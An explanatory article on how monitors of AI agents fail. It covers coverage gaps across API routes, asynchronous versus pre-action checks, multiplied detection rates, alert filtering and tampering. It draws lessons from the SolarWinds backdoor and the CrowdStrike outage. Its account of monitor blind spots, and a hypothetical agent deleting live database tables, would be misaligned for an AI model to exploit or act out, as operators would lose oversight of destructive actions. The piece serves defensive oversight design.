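# How the Monitors That Oversee AI Agents Fail, and Who Checks Them

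## How AI agents are monitored and where a monitor can fail

Monitoring an AI agent means recording what it does and checking the record for behavior its operators do not want. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages, and it may work for hours from a single instruction. People cannot read fast enough to keep up, so companies leave most of the checking to software called monitors. A monitor is a classifier (a model that sorts its inputs into categories) or a second language model that reads the agent's actions or written reasoning and flags what looks wrong.

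AI companies, outside organizations and governments already use such monitors when they train, test and deploy AI systems, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, wants to measure how well the monitors perform because their performance affects how much monitoring a powerful agent needs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic and many others, recommends reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) for signs of intent to misbehave. The paper also says that this method, like all other known oversight methods, misses some misbehavior.

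Monitors can also fail in ordinary ways, like any other software. For example, a log stops arriving, an update shifts the scores, or a migration drops a setting. The agent keeps working, and the people who rely on the monitor may see no sign that anything has changed.

### One session, from the log to the response

Suppose an insurance firm asks a coding agent to delete archived tables from a customer database. The agent misreads the instruction and starts deleting tables that the claims department still uses. The oversight pipeline is the chain of steps between that mistake and someone stopping it.

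First, a program has to record the instruction, the agent's reasoning, and each command and its result, then pass the record to the monitor. The monitor assesses it, perhaps giving a number for how suspicious the session looks or a written verdict. Most companies would not send every flag to a person, so a filter drops flags below a threshold, merges duplicates and discards kinds of alert that have usually turned out harmless. A reviewer opens what remains, compares the agent's actions with the instruction and decides whether to escalate. The response comes only after that, and here it would mean stopping the agent and restoring the tables from a backup. Some systems shorten this process by letting the monitor stop the session itself and asking a person to review it afterwards.

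OpenAI sells a system of this shorter kind to its customers. Its developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a check on whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly in consequential work, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. A flag establishes only that the agent's actions need review. When the system stops a conversation, the customer's application receives an error code. OpenAI tells the customer to send out no further actions, keep the records, and have the responsible person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

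Customers can also subscribe to alerts. Each alert contains an identifier but no details, so the customer's software must fetch those separately, using a key with the right permission. The field for the reason may be empty. Another field shows whether the system registered a block on the conversation, but OpenAI notes that this does not confirm that the agent stopped. The alerts also do not provide a complete audit history.

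OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a help page for the same system, describes two kinds of alert subscription, one set up project by project for traffic through the developer interface and the other for a company's ChatGPT workspace. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, falls under the first when a programmer logs in with a developer key and under the second when the programmer signs in with ChatGPT. A firm that has set up only one will receive no alerts about Codex sessions that fall under the other, and nothing in its alert inbox will show the gap.

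### Checking before an action and checking after it

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring is asynchronous, so the agent keeps working while the monitor reads. The agent may therefore complete an action before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo that action. In the insurance example, stopping the conversation saves only the tables the agent had not yet reached.

The alternative is to hold an action until something approves it. OpenAI's Codex runs inside a sandbox that sets where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, and *Running Codex safely* explains how approval rules determine when it must ask to go further. A person can answer these requests, but in Auto-review mode a separate reviewer agent answers them and gives a rationale. After a refusal, OpenAI has the main agent find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. Anthropic's *Auto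 mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its own coding agent, in which an automated check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones while the agent looks for another route.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved away from asking a person to approve each action, because users who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. In a post on its internal use of Auto-review, OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. Most actions run inside the sandbox without approval, and the reviewer agent approves around 99% of the small fraction that need review.

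Those figures also show that this kind of check covers little of an agent's work. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists as a limitation that the reviewer evaluates only actions for which the agent requests permission to cross a boundary. If the insurance firm has already given its agent write access to the whole database, the deletions cross no boundary and the reviewer never receives them. A rule that permits every command starting with "python" also lets those commands bypass the reviewer, so OpenAI advises narrow rules.

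Timing also affects what happens when the check breaks. If an action needs approval and the reviewer is down, the system can fail closed, which means the agent waits too, and a user soon complains. An asynchronous monitor normally fails open, which means the agent finishes its task unmonitored at the usual speed, so nobody has a reason to complain.

### Coverage depends on the route

Coverage is the share of agent activity that reaches a monitor. In OpenAI's system, it depends largely on which interface a programmer chose rather than on how risky the activity is. Developers send requests to OpenAI's models through an API, a set of addresses and formats that one program uses to call another, and OpenAI offers more than one. OpenAI's developer documentation describes their treatment as follows.

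| Route of the request | Does this system monitor it? | Can it stop the conversation automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with none of these | Yes | No; it can send alerts if the customer has configured them |
| Chat Completions API | No; other safety checks still apply | No |

The three mechanisms in the first row all preserve context. Persisted reasoning carries the model's earlier reasoning over to the next request, a WebSocket is a connection that stays open, and compaction condenses a long conversation so that it can continue. OpenAI's system needs at least one of them to recognize a new request as the continuation of a conversation it has flagged, and block it.

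So the same agent, deleting the same tables, could trigger a stop, an alert or nothing from this system, depending on which interface the programmer chose. The programmer may have made that choice long before, for reasons unrelated to safety. Even a careful customer could be unsure which requests are monitored, because OpenAI's help page covers less than its developer documentation. The help page mentions monitoring only for the first row's requests, and only for OpenAI's Astra models.

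Other safeguards also vary by access route, which can make the results of an outside test harder to interpret. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, published interim results from a study of seven AI products before the US midterm elections. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the study. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. For Anthropic's Claude, the share was one in three. NPR's November 2026 article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reported Anthropic's reply that part of the test had used the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive.

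The reply is plausible on its face. Claude's web and mobile apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions and current information, and Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that updates to it do not apply to the API. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) likewise describes the company's instructions on political neutrality, and the banner that directs voters to a reliable source, as features of the Claude.ai website. But according to NPR, the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards explain little of the error rate. These safeguards help Claude give good answers, while a monitor watches an agent, but the same testing problem applies to monitors. Testing a monitor through one route does not measure how well it works through another.

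### The product of the rates

A monitor's detection rate is the share of bad cases reaching it that it flags. A company that reports a 90% detection rate has described one link in the chain, and the chance of catching a bad session is the product of all of them:

P(caught) = P(covered) × P(delivered, if covered) × P(flagged, if delivered) × P(kept by the filter, if flagged) × P(escalated, if kept)

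Each rate is conditional, which is to say that it counts only the bad sessions that got through the step before. "Covered" here means that the session took a route with a monitor on it, and "delivered" that its record then arrived. With invented but not outlandish numbers, 1,000 bad sessions fare like this:

| Step | Rate | Bad sessions still in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.95 | 950 |
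| Delivery of the record | 0.998 | 948 |
| Detection by the monitor | 0.90 | 853 |
| Survival of the filter | 0.80 | 683 |
| Escalation by a reviewer | 0.90 | 614 |

The pipeline catches about 61%, although the monitor alone scores 90%. Of the 386 sessions that escape, the monitor misses 95 and the filter discards 171. A perfect monitor in the same pipeline would raise the share caught only to 68%. Keeping the current monitor but getting the filter to retain 95% of true alerts would raise it to 73%.

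Averages can make these figures look better than they are. Coverage of 0.95 over all traffic overstates protection if bad sessions cluster on the routes without a monitor. If half of the bad sessions are on those routes, coverage of bad sessions drops to 0.50 and the whole product to about 32%. An average delivery rate can similarly hide an outage. Assuming steady traffic, a log collector that loses two records in a thousand at random has a delivery rate of 0.998 for the month, and so does one that works perfectly except for a single 86-minute outage, during which the chance of catching anything is zero.

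The product covers only one path to discovery, and there may be others. If a second, independent check caught half of all bad sessions, the two together would catch about 81%. But independence is hard to achieve. For example, two monitors that read the same log will both fail when logging stops.

### A handful of bad sessions among a million

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when harmless sessions vastly outnumber bad ones. If ten of a million sessions are bad, a monitor with a 90% detection rate will flag nine of them. If its false alarm rate is 0.1%, meaning that it flags one harmless session in a thousand, it will also flag about 1,000 harmless sessions, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be correct.

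The filter is needed because most alerts are false, and its losses are hard to avoid for the same reason. A reviewer who opens all 1,009 alerts sees about 111 false ones for every true one, which is likely to cause the sort of fatigue that Anthropic describes. Suppose the filter discards 95% of the false alarms and, as before, keeps 80% of the true ones. The reviewer then has a manageable 57 or so alerts to check, but they include only seven of the nine true ones.

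OpenAI made a trade of this kind when it trained a model to review code for errors. It says it deliberately accepted modestly lower recall (another name for the detection rate), and argues that people bypass a system that is slow, noisy or cumbersome. That argument is strong for a tool that programmers can switch off. It applies less well to a monitor for rare and serious misconduct, because if two alerts in nine are lost, those two may be the important ones.

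When real events are rare, a broken monitor is also hard to detect from the number of alerts it produces. If false alarms occur independently, a count that averages 1,000 will typically vary by about 32 in either direction by chance. A fault that removed all nine true alerts but none of the false ones would lower the total by less than that, so the drop would be hard to notice.

### Four failures that look like a quiet day

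The simplest failure is that the monitor receives nothing, either because the session took a route the monitor doesn't cover or because the collector crashed. If all records stop at once, a team used to seeing a thousand raw alerts should notice. A team that sees only filtered and escalated cases may not, because it can normally go a week without one. Losing a single route among many is also hard to notice, because it barely changes the total. To catch these gaps, somebody has to count the sessions the agents ran and compare that count with the records the monitor received.

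That count can be right even when the records give a false picture. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* treats monitorability as a property of both the agent and the monitor, since some agents may have thoughts that are harder to understand than others. Written reasoning can leave out what actually led to an action. An ordinary bug can also make the records misleading. If the log cuts off long commands, the insurance firm's monitor might receive "delete tables" and an archive's name, but not the list of live tables after it. The monitor would then mark the session harmless, a reasonable verdict given the incomplete evidence.

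A monitor can also misjudge a record even when it sees all of it. Even a trusted monitor, one that its operators assume is not working against them, makes mistakes, and its accuracy may drift over time as its inputs, model version or settings change. A reviewer can check a false alarm and mark it as wrong, but a miss produces no alert to review. To find a miss, somebody has to know the right answer in advance. One way is to run a known-answer test, which sends a case with an already settled verdict through the pipeline.

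Tampering is the hardest of the four to see from the alert screen. Someone alters the monitor's model file, its instructions or the software around it, which changes its verdicts. Unlike ordinary misjudgments, the resulting errors occur where the intruder wants them. The monitor can still flag the usual thousand harmless sessions, pass the usual tests and keep its published detection rate. To confirm that the monitor is still the one the company installed, operators need evidence about the monitor itself rather than better accuracy figures. That evidence starts with the monitor's provenance, a checkable record of where the file came from and how it was made.

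## How SolarWinds monitoring software came to carry malware

For several months in 2020, updates to a network monitoring product named Orion carried a backdoor into government departments and large companies. SolarWinds, the Texas company that makes Orion, had signed the updates as genuine, and the source code in its repository was clean. The attackers had changed the software while it was being built from that code, a step that neither SolarWinds nor its customers were checking. In April 2021 the US and British governments attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise*. Russia denied involvement, as NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* noted.

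### What Orion could reach

Orion lets an IT department see its whole network on one screen, including servers, firewalls and printers. It has to log in to the machines it monitors to collect that information. Administrators therefore commonly gave it "pervasive privileges", according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from CISA, the US agency that protects federal civilian networks. Orion also manages network settings, and its normal work uses many highly privileged accounts. An intruder who controls an Orion server can reach any machine that trusts those accounts.

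An administrator could have given Orion less access, but then it would have monitored less of the network. Anyone who wants high coverage from a monitoring tool faces a similar tradeoff.

The cleanup showed how far the access went. On December 13, 2020, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products, the only known mitigation at that point according to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise*. Industrial Cyber's *CISA instructs US agencies to turn off SolarWinds Orion products* reported that agencies also had to treat every machine Orion monitored as compromised. CISA recommended rebuilding those machines and resetting every password stored in Orion. The more machines an agency had monitored with Orion, the more it had to suspect, and it had to investigate them without its usual monitoring tool.

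### Nearly two years from entry to discovery

About five months after the attack was discovered, SolarWinds reported evidence that the attackers had been in its systems since January 2019 or earlier, at least nine months before a test they ran that October. The first accounts gave a later date. The timeline in SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021) starts in September 2019, and *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), from GAO, the US government's audit office, uses the same date. SolarWinds never established how the attackers got in.

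| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | The attackers gain access to SolarWinds' systems |
| September and October 2019 | They add harmless test code to Orion, and SolarWinds ships it |
| February 20, 2020 | They install the tool that will add a backdoor to new versions of Orion |
| March 2020 | SolarWinds starts releasing signed updates that contain the backdoor |
| Late May 2020 | The US Justice Department notices odd traffic from an Orion server |
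| June 2020 | The attackers remove the backdoor code from SolarWinds' systems |
| July to November 2020 | Security firms and customers see suspicious activity, but nobody traces it to the build |
| Late November 2020 | FireEye, a security firm and Orion customer, discovers a break-in on its own network |
| December 12, 2020 | FireEye tells SolarWinds |
| December 13, 2020 | The public learns of the attack |

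The exact days in February and September come from SolarWinds' timeline, as Cybersecurity Dive reported it, which dates the attackers' first known test to September 12. Their test code only checked whether a computer had a 32-bit or a 64-bit processor and returned a zero or a one. It went through SolarWinds' build, signing and release, and nobody objected. In effect, the attackers had run a known-answer test on the company's checks and learned that none of them would detect foreign code. SolarWinds could have run the same test on itself by having a trusted engineer slip a harmless change into a build and waiting to see who reported it.

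### How the code changed after review

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A build server then compiles this code, or translates it into a file that a computer can run. The company signs and publishes this file.

The attackers worked on SolarWinds' build server and left its source code repository, a shared store that records each change, untouched. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, named the attackers' tool SUNSPOT and analyzed it in *SUNSPOT*. Whenever the server compiled Orion, the tool replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, which investigators call SUNBURST, and restored the original when the compiling ended. A developer who opened the file before or after the build would have found the correct text. The attackers also took care not to break the build, because a failure would have sent developers looking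 for the cause.

The attackers had the build server compile source code that differed in one file from the code in the repository, so the output differed from what an untampered build would have produced. SolarWinds then signed that output.

To sign a file, a company computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes, and locks the hash with a secret key. A customer's computer recomputes the hash and uses the company's public key to check that it matches the signed one. If it does, the file has not changed since the company signed it. B(S′) passed this check because SolarWinds had signed that exact file. The customer's computer had no way to check whether the file matched S.

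Other checks had similar limits:

| Check | What it could establish | Why the backdoor got through |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the source code | The repository held the code that the developers intended | The attackers left the repository alone |
| The build | The code compiled without errors | The attackers had made sure theirs would |
| The signature | SolarWinds had signed this exact file | The change came before the signing |
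| Download from SolarWinds' website | The customer had the official update | The official update contained the backdoor |
| Einstein, the federal intrusion detection system | Network traffic matched no known threat | The technique was new, and Einstein did not scan software updates |

Former CISA director Christopher Krebs explained the limits of Einstein to NPR. A customer who tested the update on a spare machine before installing it widely could easily have missed the backdoor too. According to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks and then disguised its traffic as Orion's own.

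Even if all of these checks worked as designed, they would not show whether the signed file equaled B(S). To find out, somebody would have had to build Orion again somewhere else or take the finished file apart.

### 18,000 downloads and fewer than 100 break-ins

The figure of 18,000 victims often given in news reports counts customers who might have been exposed. ClearanceJobs' *Pull the Plug CISA’s Emergency Directive on the SolarWinds Compromise* (2020) reported that 33,000 of SolarWinds' more than 300,000 customers had active maintenance contracts during the period of exposure, and that the company at first estimated that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version. SolarWinds later said the figure came from its download records. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not reach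 the attackers. The company estimated from a sample of internet address lookups that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, or about one in 180 of those who downloaded it.

SolarWinds benefits from a low estimate, although it says US government entities and other researchers reached estimates consistent with its own. CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* puts the victims of the whole campaign at nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies. This slightly higher total may include organizations the attackers entered by other means. CISA found some cases that began with guessed passwords or poorly secured administrator accounts, and some victims that did not use Orion.

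The attackers also made discovery less likely by using so few of their backdoors. Suppose they had pursued 100 of the 18,000 customers with the update. An investigator who picked 50 of the 18,000 at random and searched their networks for stolen data or misused accounts would have had about a 24% chance of finding even one victim. But each of the 18,000 still had to find out whether the attackers had pursued it. CISA warned that the backdoor sent an initial message to the attackers' domain whether or not they went on to use it, so such a message from a customer's Orion server did not show that the customer had been pursued.

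### Several warnings and one discovery

The Justice Department came close to finding the backdoor more than six months before FireEye did. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) cites Wired's reporting that in late May 2020 the department noticed a server running a trial version of Orion communicating with an unfamiliar system. The department contacted SolarWinds and named a file that might be involved. According to the Wired passage in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*, the company's engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code, and the exchange stopped after some weeks. The backdoor was not in the source code, so reading the source would not have revealed it.

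In early July the security firm Volexity traced suspicious activity on a client's computers to what it thought might be a bad Orion update. Its founder, Steven Adair, told NPR that the firm cleaned up the client's systems but did not think it had enough evidence to tell SolarWinds or the government. About three months later another firm, Palo Alto Networks, found a backdoor that seemed to come from Orion. It and SolarWinds investigated together but could not identify the cause, and SolarWinds closed the ticket. Each team had seen one odd server. Together, their reports would have pointed to Orion much more strongly, but nobody was responsible for collecting them.

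FireEye's discovery began with an alert unrelated to Orion. In late November, its security team saw that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. FireEye told Congress that people do this all the time when a popular new phone comes out, so the alert seemed likely to be harmless. Someone on the team called the employee anyway and learned that the phone belonged to somebody else.

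More than 100 FireEye employees then worked on the case for weeks. They traced the intruder back to a SolarWinds server, which had the earliest sign of compromise, and found nothing before that. The remaining possibility was that Orion itself had let the intruder in. The Record reported that FireEye examined 4,000 executable files and decompiled millions of lines of code, turning finished files back into a form its engineers could read. FireEye found the backdoor this way. Kevin Mandia, its chief executive, said the company would have had no reason to take SolarWinds' software apart without the thousands of hours of forensic work it had already done.

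FireEye found the malware because it examined B(S′) directly. Few other customers could have done the same, since most do not employ 100 people who know how to investigate a break-in. Even FireEye would have had no reason to look if the attackers had left its network alone.

### Building twice and comparing

The most direct way to close the gap is to build the software twice, in different places, and compare the results. This works best if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets the same file, byte for byte. Many builds are not reproducible at first, because a compiler may write the current time or a folder name into the file, or process its inputs in a different order each time. Engineers have to remove all these differences. Each builder then hashes its own file, and if the hashes differ, something went wrong on at least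 one machine. An independent builder of Orion would have produced B(S) while SolarWinds published B(S′), so the comparison would have failed at the first release with a backdoor, and probably months earlier, on the attackers' test code.

Outsiders can make this comparison for open-source software, but Orion's source code is private. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with separate user credentials, and says it compares the results itself. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three to go unnoticed.

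The benefit depends on how separate the environments are. If an attacker has a 2% chance of getting into each one in a given year, and the three are fully independent, the chance of getting into all of them is 0.02³, or eight in a million. If one stolen administrator password opens all three, the chance is 2% again. Comparing builds also does not detect malicious code in the repository or a compromised compiler that every builder uses, because the resulting files are all bad in the same way and therefore match.

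Another remedy is to record each file's provenance during the build, including the source version, tools and commands. Once the build system signs this record, it is called an attestation. Provenance alone might not have exposed SUNSPOT, which changed the source after the build server had fetched the correct version from the repository. The server could have signed a record that named the clean source for a file with a backdoor in it. To be much use, the record has to come from a system that an intruder on the build server cannot control and that observes what the compiler receives.

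### What suppliers had to promise

The US government's response relied largely on suppliers' own statements about their practices. After a series of serious incidents, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-22-18 in September 2022, and in March 2024 the White House approved a standard form for it, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*. Before using certain software, federal agencies had to collect this form, on which the producer declared that it followed a set of secure development practices. The form was also called an attestation, but unlike the kind a build system signs, it described how a company worked in general, so an agency could not use it to check a particular file.

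The Trump administration dropped the requirement on January 23, 2026. The budget office director's memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), called the process unproven and burdensome and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Under the memorandum, each agency sets its own requirements. It must keep an inventory of its software and hardware, and it may still use the old form. Its contracts may also let it request a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. *Software De-Simplified* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the administration had already withdrawn a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules.

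Some in the industry disagreed with Vought about the burden. Lipner, writing for the software security group SAFECode in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, says the group did not find the form especially burdensome. Its main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own guidance. But Vought has a point about catching a case like Orion, because a supplier could have signed the form in good faith while SUNSPOT was running on its build server. A bill of materials would probably not have helped either, because the attackers changed a file that belonged to Orion, and the list of components could have stayed the same.

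In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about weak security. Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which claimed that SolarWinds had secure development practices, network monitoring, and controls on passwords and access. Downes, Friedlander and colleagues (2024) explain in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* that a federal judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 but let those about the Security Statement proceed. Their law firm wrote a brief supporting SolarWinds' side on one of the dismissed claims.

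The judge also rejected the SEC's argument that SolarWinds should have escalated two earlier customer incidents internally. Neither had looked significant at the time, and the judge held that the SEC was reasoning from hindsight. The ruling is fair to the people who handled the tickets, but it also means the law gave companies little reason to connect such weak signals.

In April 2025, SolarWinds and Brown asked the court to rule in their favor on the remaining claims, and the two sides reached a preliminary settlement that summer, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation*. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, which means it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's discretion and says it does not necessarily reflect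 the agency's position on any other case. Neither side admitted wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the Security Statement was false.

### How far the comparison with AI monitors goes

An AI monitor can have some of the same access as Orion. The insurance firm's monitor reads every command its agent runs and every result, so its input includes customer records and any passwords that end up in the log. If it can stop sessions, whoever controls the monitor can stop the firm's agents too. But a monitor needs much less access than Orion had. It can work with read access to the logs and permission to return a score, without accounts on the machines where the agents work. This setup limits what an intruder can do with the monitor. Wide access is a problem for security tools generally, as the later compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, also showed.

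Orion's customers installed the update because SolarWinds had signed it. A firm that buys a monitor will usually install the vendor's updates for the same reason, and its reviewers will leave a session alone because the monitor marked it harmless. An attacker who changes the monitor once, at the vendor, can exploit both the firm's trust in the vendor and the reviewers' trust in the monitor.

The remedies work less well for a monitor model, because it has no readable source code. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions) that it learned in training. Training is the closest equivalent to a build, but it is expensive to repeat. Two runs on the same data will also usually produce different weights, because processors can add numbers in a slightly different order, which changes the rounding. A mismatch would therefore not be evidence of tampering. Engineers also can't decompile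 the weights to look for a suspicious routine, the way FireEye decompiled Orion.

Comparison still works for everything that happens after training. The firm can hash the weights it tested and check that the server is running a file with the same hash. Vendors often convert weights to a more compact format to save memory. If the conversion is repeatable, two teams can do it separately and compare the results. The monitor's instructions, its alert threshold and the filter's code are ordinary text and software, so reproducible builds can protect them fully. Signing the model file also helps, but like SolarWinds' signature, it proves nothing about what happened before the signing.

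A tampered monitor might also leave fewer clues than Orion did. SUNBURST had to contact the attackers' servers, and the Justice Department noticed the traffic. A monitor altered to pass certain sessions as harmless does not need to contact anyone. FireEye could also take apart the copy of Orion on its own server, while a firm whose monitor runs on the vendor's computers receives only verdicts. That firm might learn of the problem only through something unrelated to the monitor, as FireEye did with the second phone. At the insurance firm, for example, a claims clerk might open a customer's file and find it empty.

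## How a CrowdStrike security update crashed the machines it protected

On July 19, 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. According to Channel Dive, the crash paralyzed airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, and cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

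### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to detect and block attacks. Some of what the sensor looks for is built into its code. The rest comes from detection rules, which CrowdStrike sends out as data files between sensor versions.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of its sensor, which added a type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism that lets programs pass data to each other. Each rule was a set of patterns that the sensor compared with facts about a pipe. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file defining the new rule type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

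The mismatch did no harm for almost five months, because no rule required the sensor to read the 21st field. A wildcard in a field matches any value, so the sensor doesn't need to check what the value is. The rules in CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field, and so did the first four rules it sent to customers, in March and April.

On July 19 the company sent out two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had first compared them with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed them. But the definition was wrong about the sensor, so a rule could match it and still crash a computer.

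The next time Windows notified the sensor about a pipe, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 without checking how long the list was. It read whatever came next in memory and treated it as the address of some text. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

Loading the new file on a single test computer would very likely have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company relied instead on a March stress test, the validator and the good record of earlier rules. Neither the stress test nor the earlier rules had used the 21st field, and the validator worked from the wrong definition.

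### Why the sensor took Windows down with it

When an ordinary program crashes, Windows closes it and keeps running. Part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and every other program. Kernel code can't fail and restart separately from the rest of the system, so an error there can stop the whole machine.

Security companies accept this risk because running in the kernel has advantages, which Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) lists. Kernel code can see activity across the whole system, and it can load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. It is also harder to disable, even for an intruder with administrator rights.

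The sensor's early start made recovery harder. The sensor had saved the bad file to disk, so a computer that restarted could load the file and crash again. Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those already stuck. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reported that CrowdStrike's fix for the stuck machines was to start each one in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and delete the file. Ten days after the crash, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

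Microsoft recommends keeping only a small part of a security product in the kernel, to collect data and block threats. The rest, including the part that reads rule files, can run as an ordinary program. With that design, the July rule would probably have crashed only the rule reader, which Windows could have restarted.

### Code in stages, rules all at once

CrowdStrike released the sensor's code far more carefully. It ran each new version on its own computers first, then gave it to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

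CrowdStrike sent detection rules to every customer at once, and customers could not control the timing. A hospital that stayed on an older version of the sensor to let others find the bugs first would still have received the bad rule if that version was 7.11 or later and the hospital's computers were online. CrowdStrike had Microsoft certify each version of the sensor with the rule files current at the time, so the certification did not cover the rules released later, in July.

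CrowdStrike had good reason to release new rules faster than new versions of its software, because attackers change their methods quickly and a rule that takes weeks to arrive may be useless. The company accurately describes the rules as configuration data rather than code. But code in the kernel acted on that data, so a new rule could change what the kernel did, just as a new version could.

### The settings of an AI monitor

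An AI monitor has the same division. Its model corresponds to the sensor's code, and a company would normally test a new model before using it. But the verdicts also depend on the prompt that tells the model what to look for, the threshold above which a score becomes an alert, and the list of categories that count as misbehavior. Anyone with access can edit these in a minute. For the insurance firm and its coding agent, small edits could have large effects:

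| Setting | Edit | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Someone adds "ignore routine maintenance" | The monitor takes the deletion of live tables for maintenance |
| Threshold | Someone raises it from 70 to 80 to reduce false alarms | Sessions that score between 70 and 80 no longer reach a reviewer |
| Category list | Someone adds "destructive database change" to the monitor's list but not to the filter's | The filter discards every alert in the new category |

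A mismatch like CrowdStrike's could also arise between the prompt and the threshold. Suppose an engineer rewrites the prompt to ask for a score from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, but leaves the threshold at 70. A validator that allows any number from 0 to 100 will accept every new score, but none will be high enough to trigger an alert. The insurance firm's only sign of the fault would be an empty alert queue, whereas CrowdStrike's customers noticed theirs at once because their computers stopped working.

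If a vendor runs the monitor and edits its prompt, the firm can get different verdicts even though the model's version number has not changed.

### Failing open and failing closed

A monitor can also stop working entirely, so its operator needs to decide beforehand whether the agent will then continue (failing open) or wait (failing closed). CrowdStrike had designed its rule reader to handle bad rules without crashing, which amounts to failing open. The July fault crashed the computers despite that design, so they failed closed.

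Failing closed and failing open do different kinds of harm. Suppose the insurance firm runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and its monitor breaks for six hours, which affects 2,500 sessions. If the monitor fails closed, all 2,500 are delayed. If it fails open, they all run, and at the earlier example's rate of ten bad sessions per million, the firm should expect 0.025 bad ones among them. The pipeline would have caught about 61% of those, so the outage lets through about 0.015 bad sessions that would otherwise have been caught.

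If each delay costs $5, failing closed is worth it only if catching a bad session saves more than about $820,000. Losing the claims tables might cost that much if the firm had no backup, and far less if it had one. But that threshold holds only if bad sessions are no more common during the outage than at other times. An intruder who knows the monitor is down, or who took it down, will choose that moment to act. If bad sessions became 100 times as common, the break-even point would fall to about $8,200.

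Stopping an agent can also do damage. If it is halfway through moving records from one database to another, some records may end up in both and others in neither. A firm that stops its agents when their monitor fails therefore needs to let them reach a safe stopping point first.

While the monitor is down, the agent could keep reading files and drafting code, which the firm can easily undo. It makes sense for the agent to wait until the monitor is running again before deleting tables, sending payments or emailing customers. The firm would save records of the unmonitored work for the monitor to score later. It would also need a separate alarm to report the outage.

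If a vendor's monitor fails closed for all of its customers, one bad prompt could stop all their agents within the hour, much as CrowdStrike's rule stopped its own customers' computers.

### Trying a change before everyone gets it

CrowdStrike now releases each new rule in stages, first to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, which it calls rings. At each stage it waits and checks for crashes, slowdowns or a jump in false alarms, and it withdraws the rule if it finds any. If it had done this in July 2024, with 1% of the affected machines in the first ring, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

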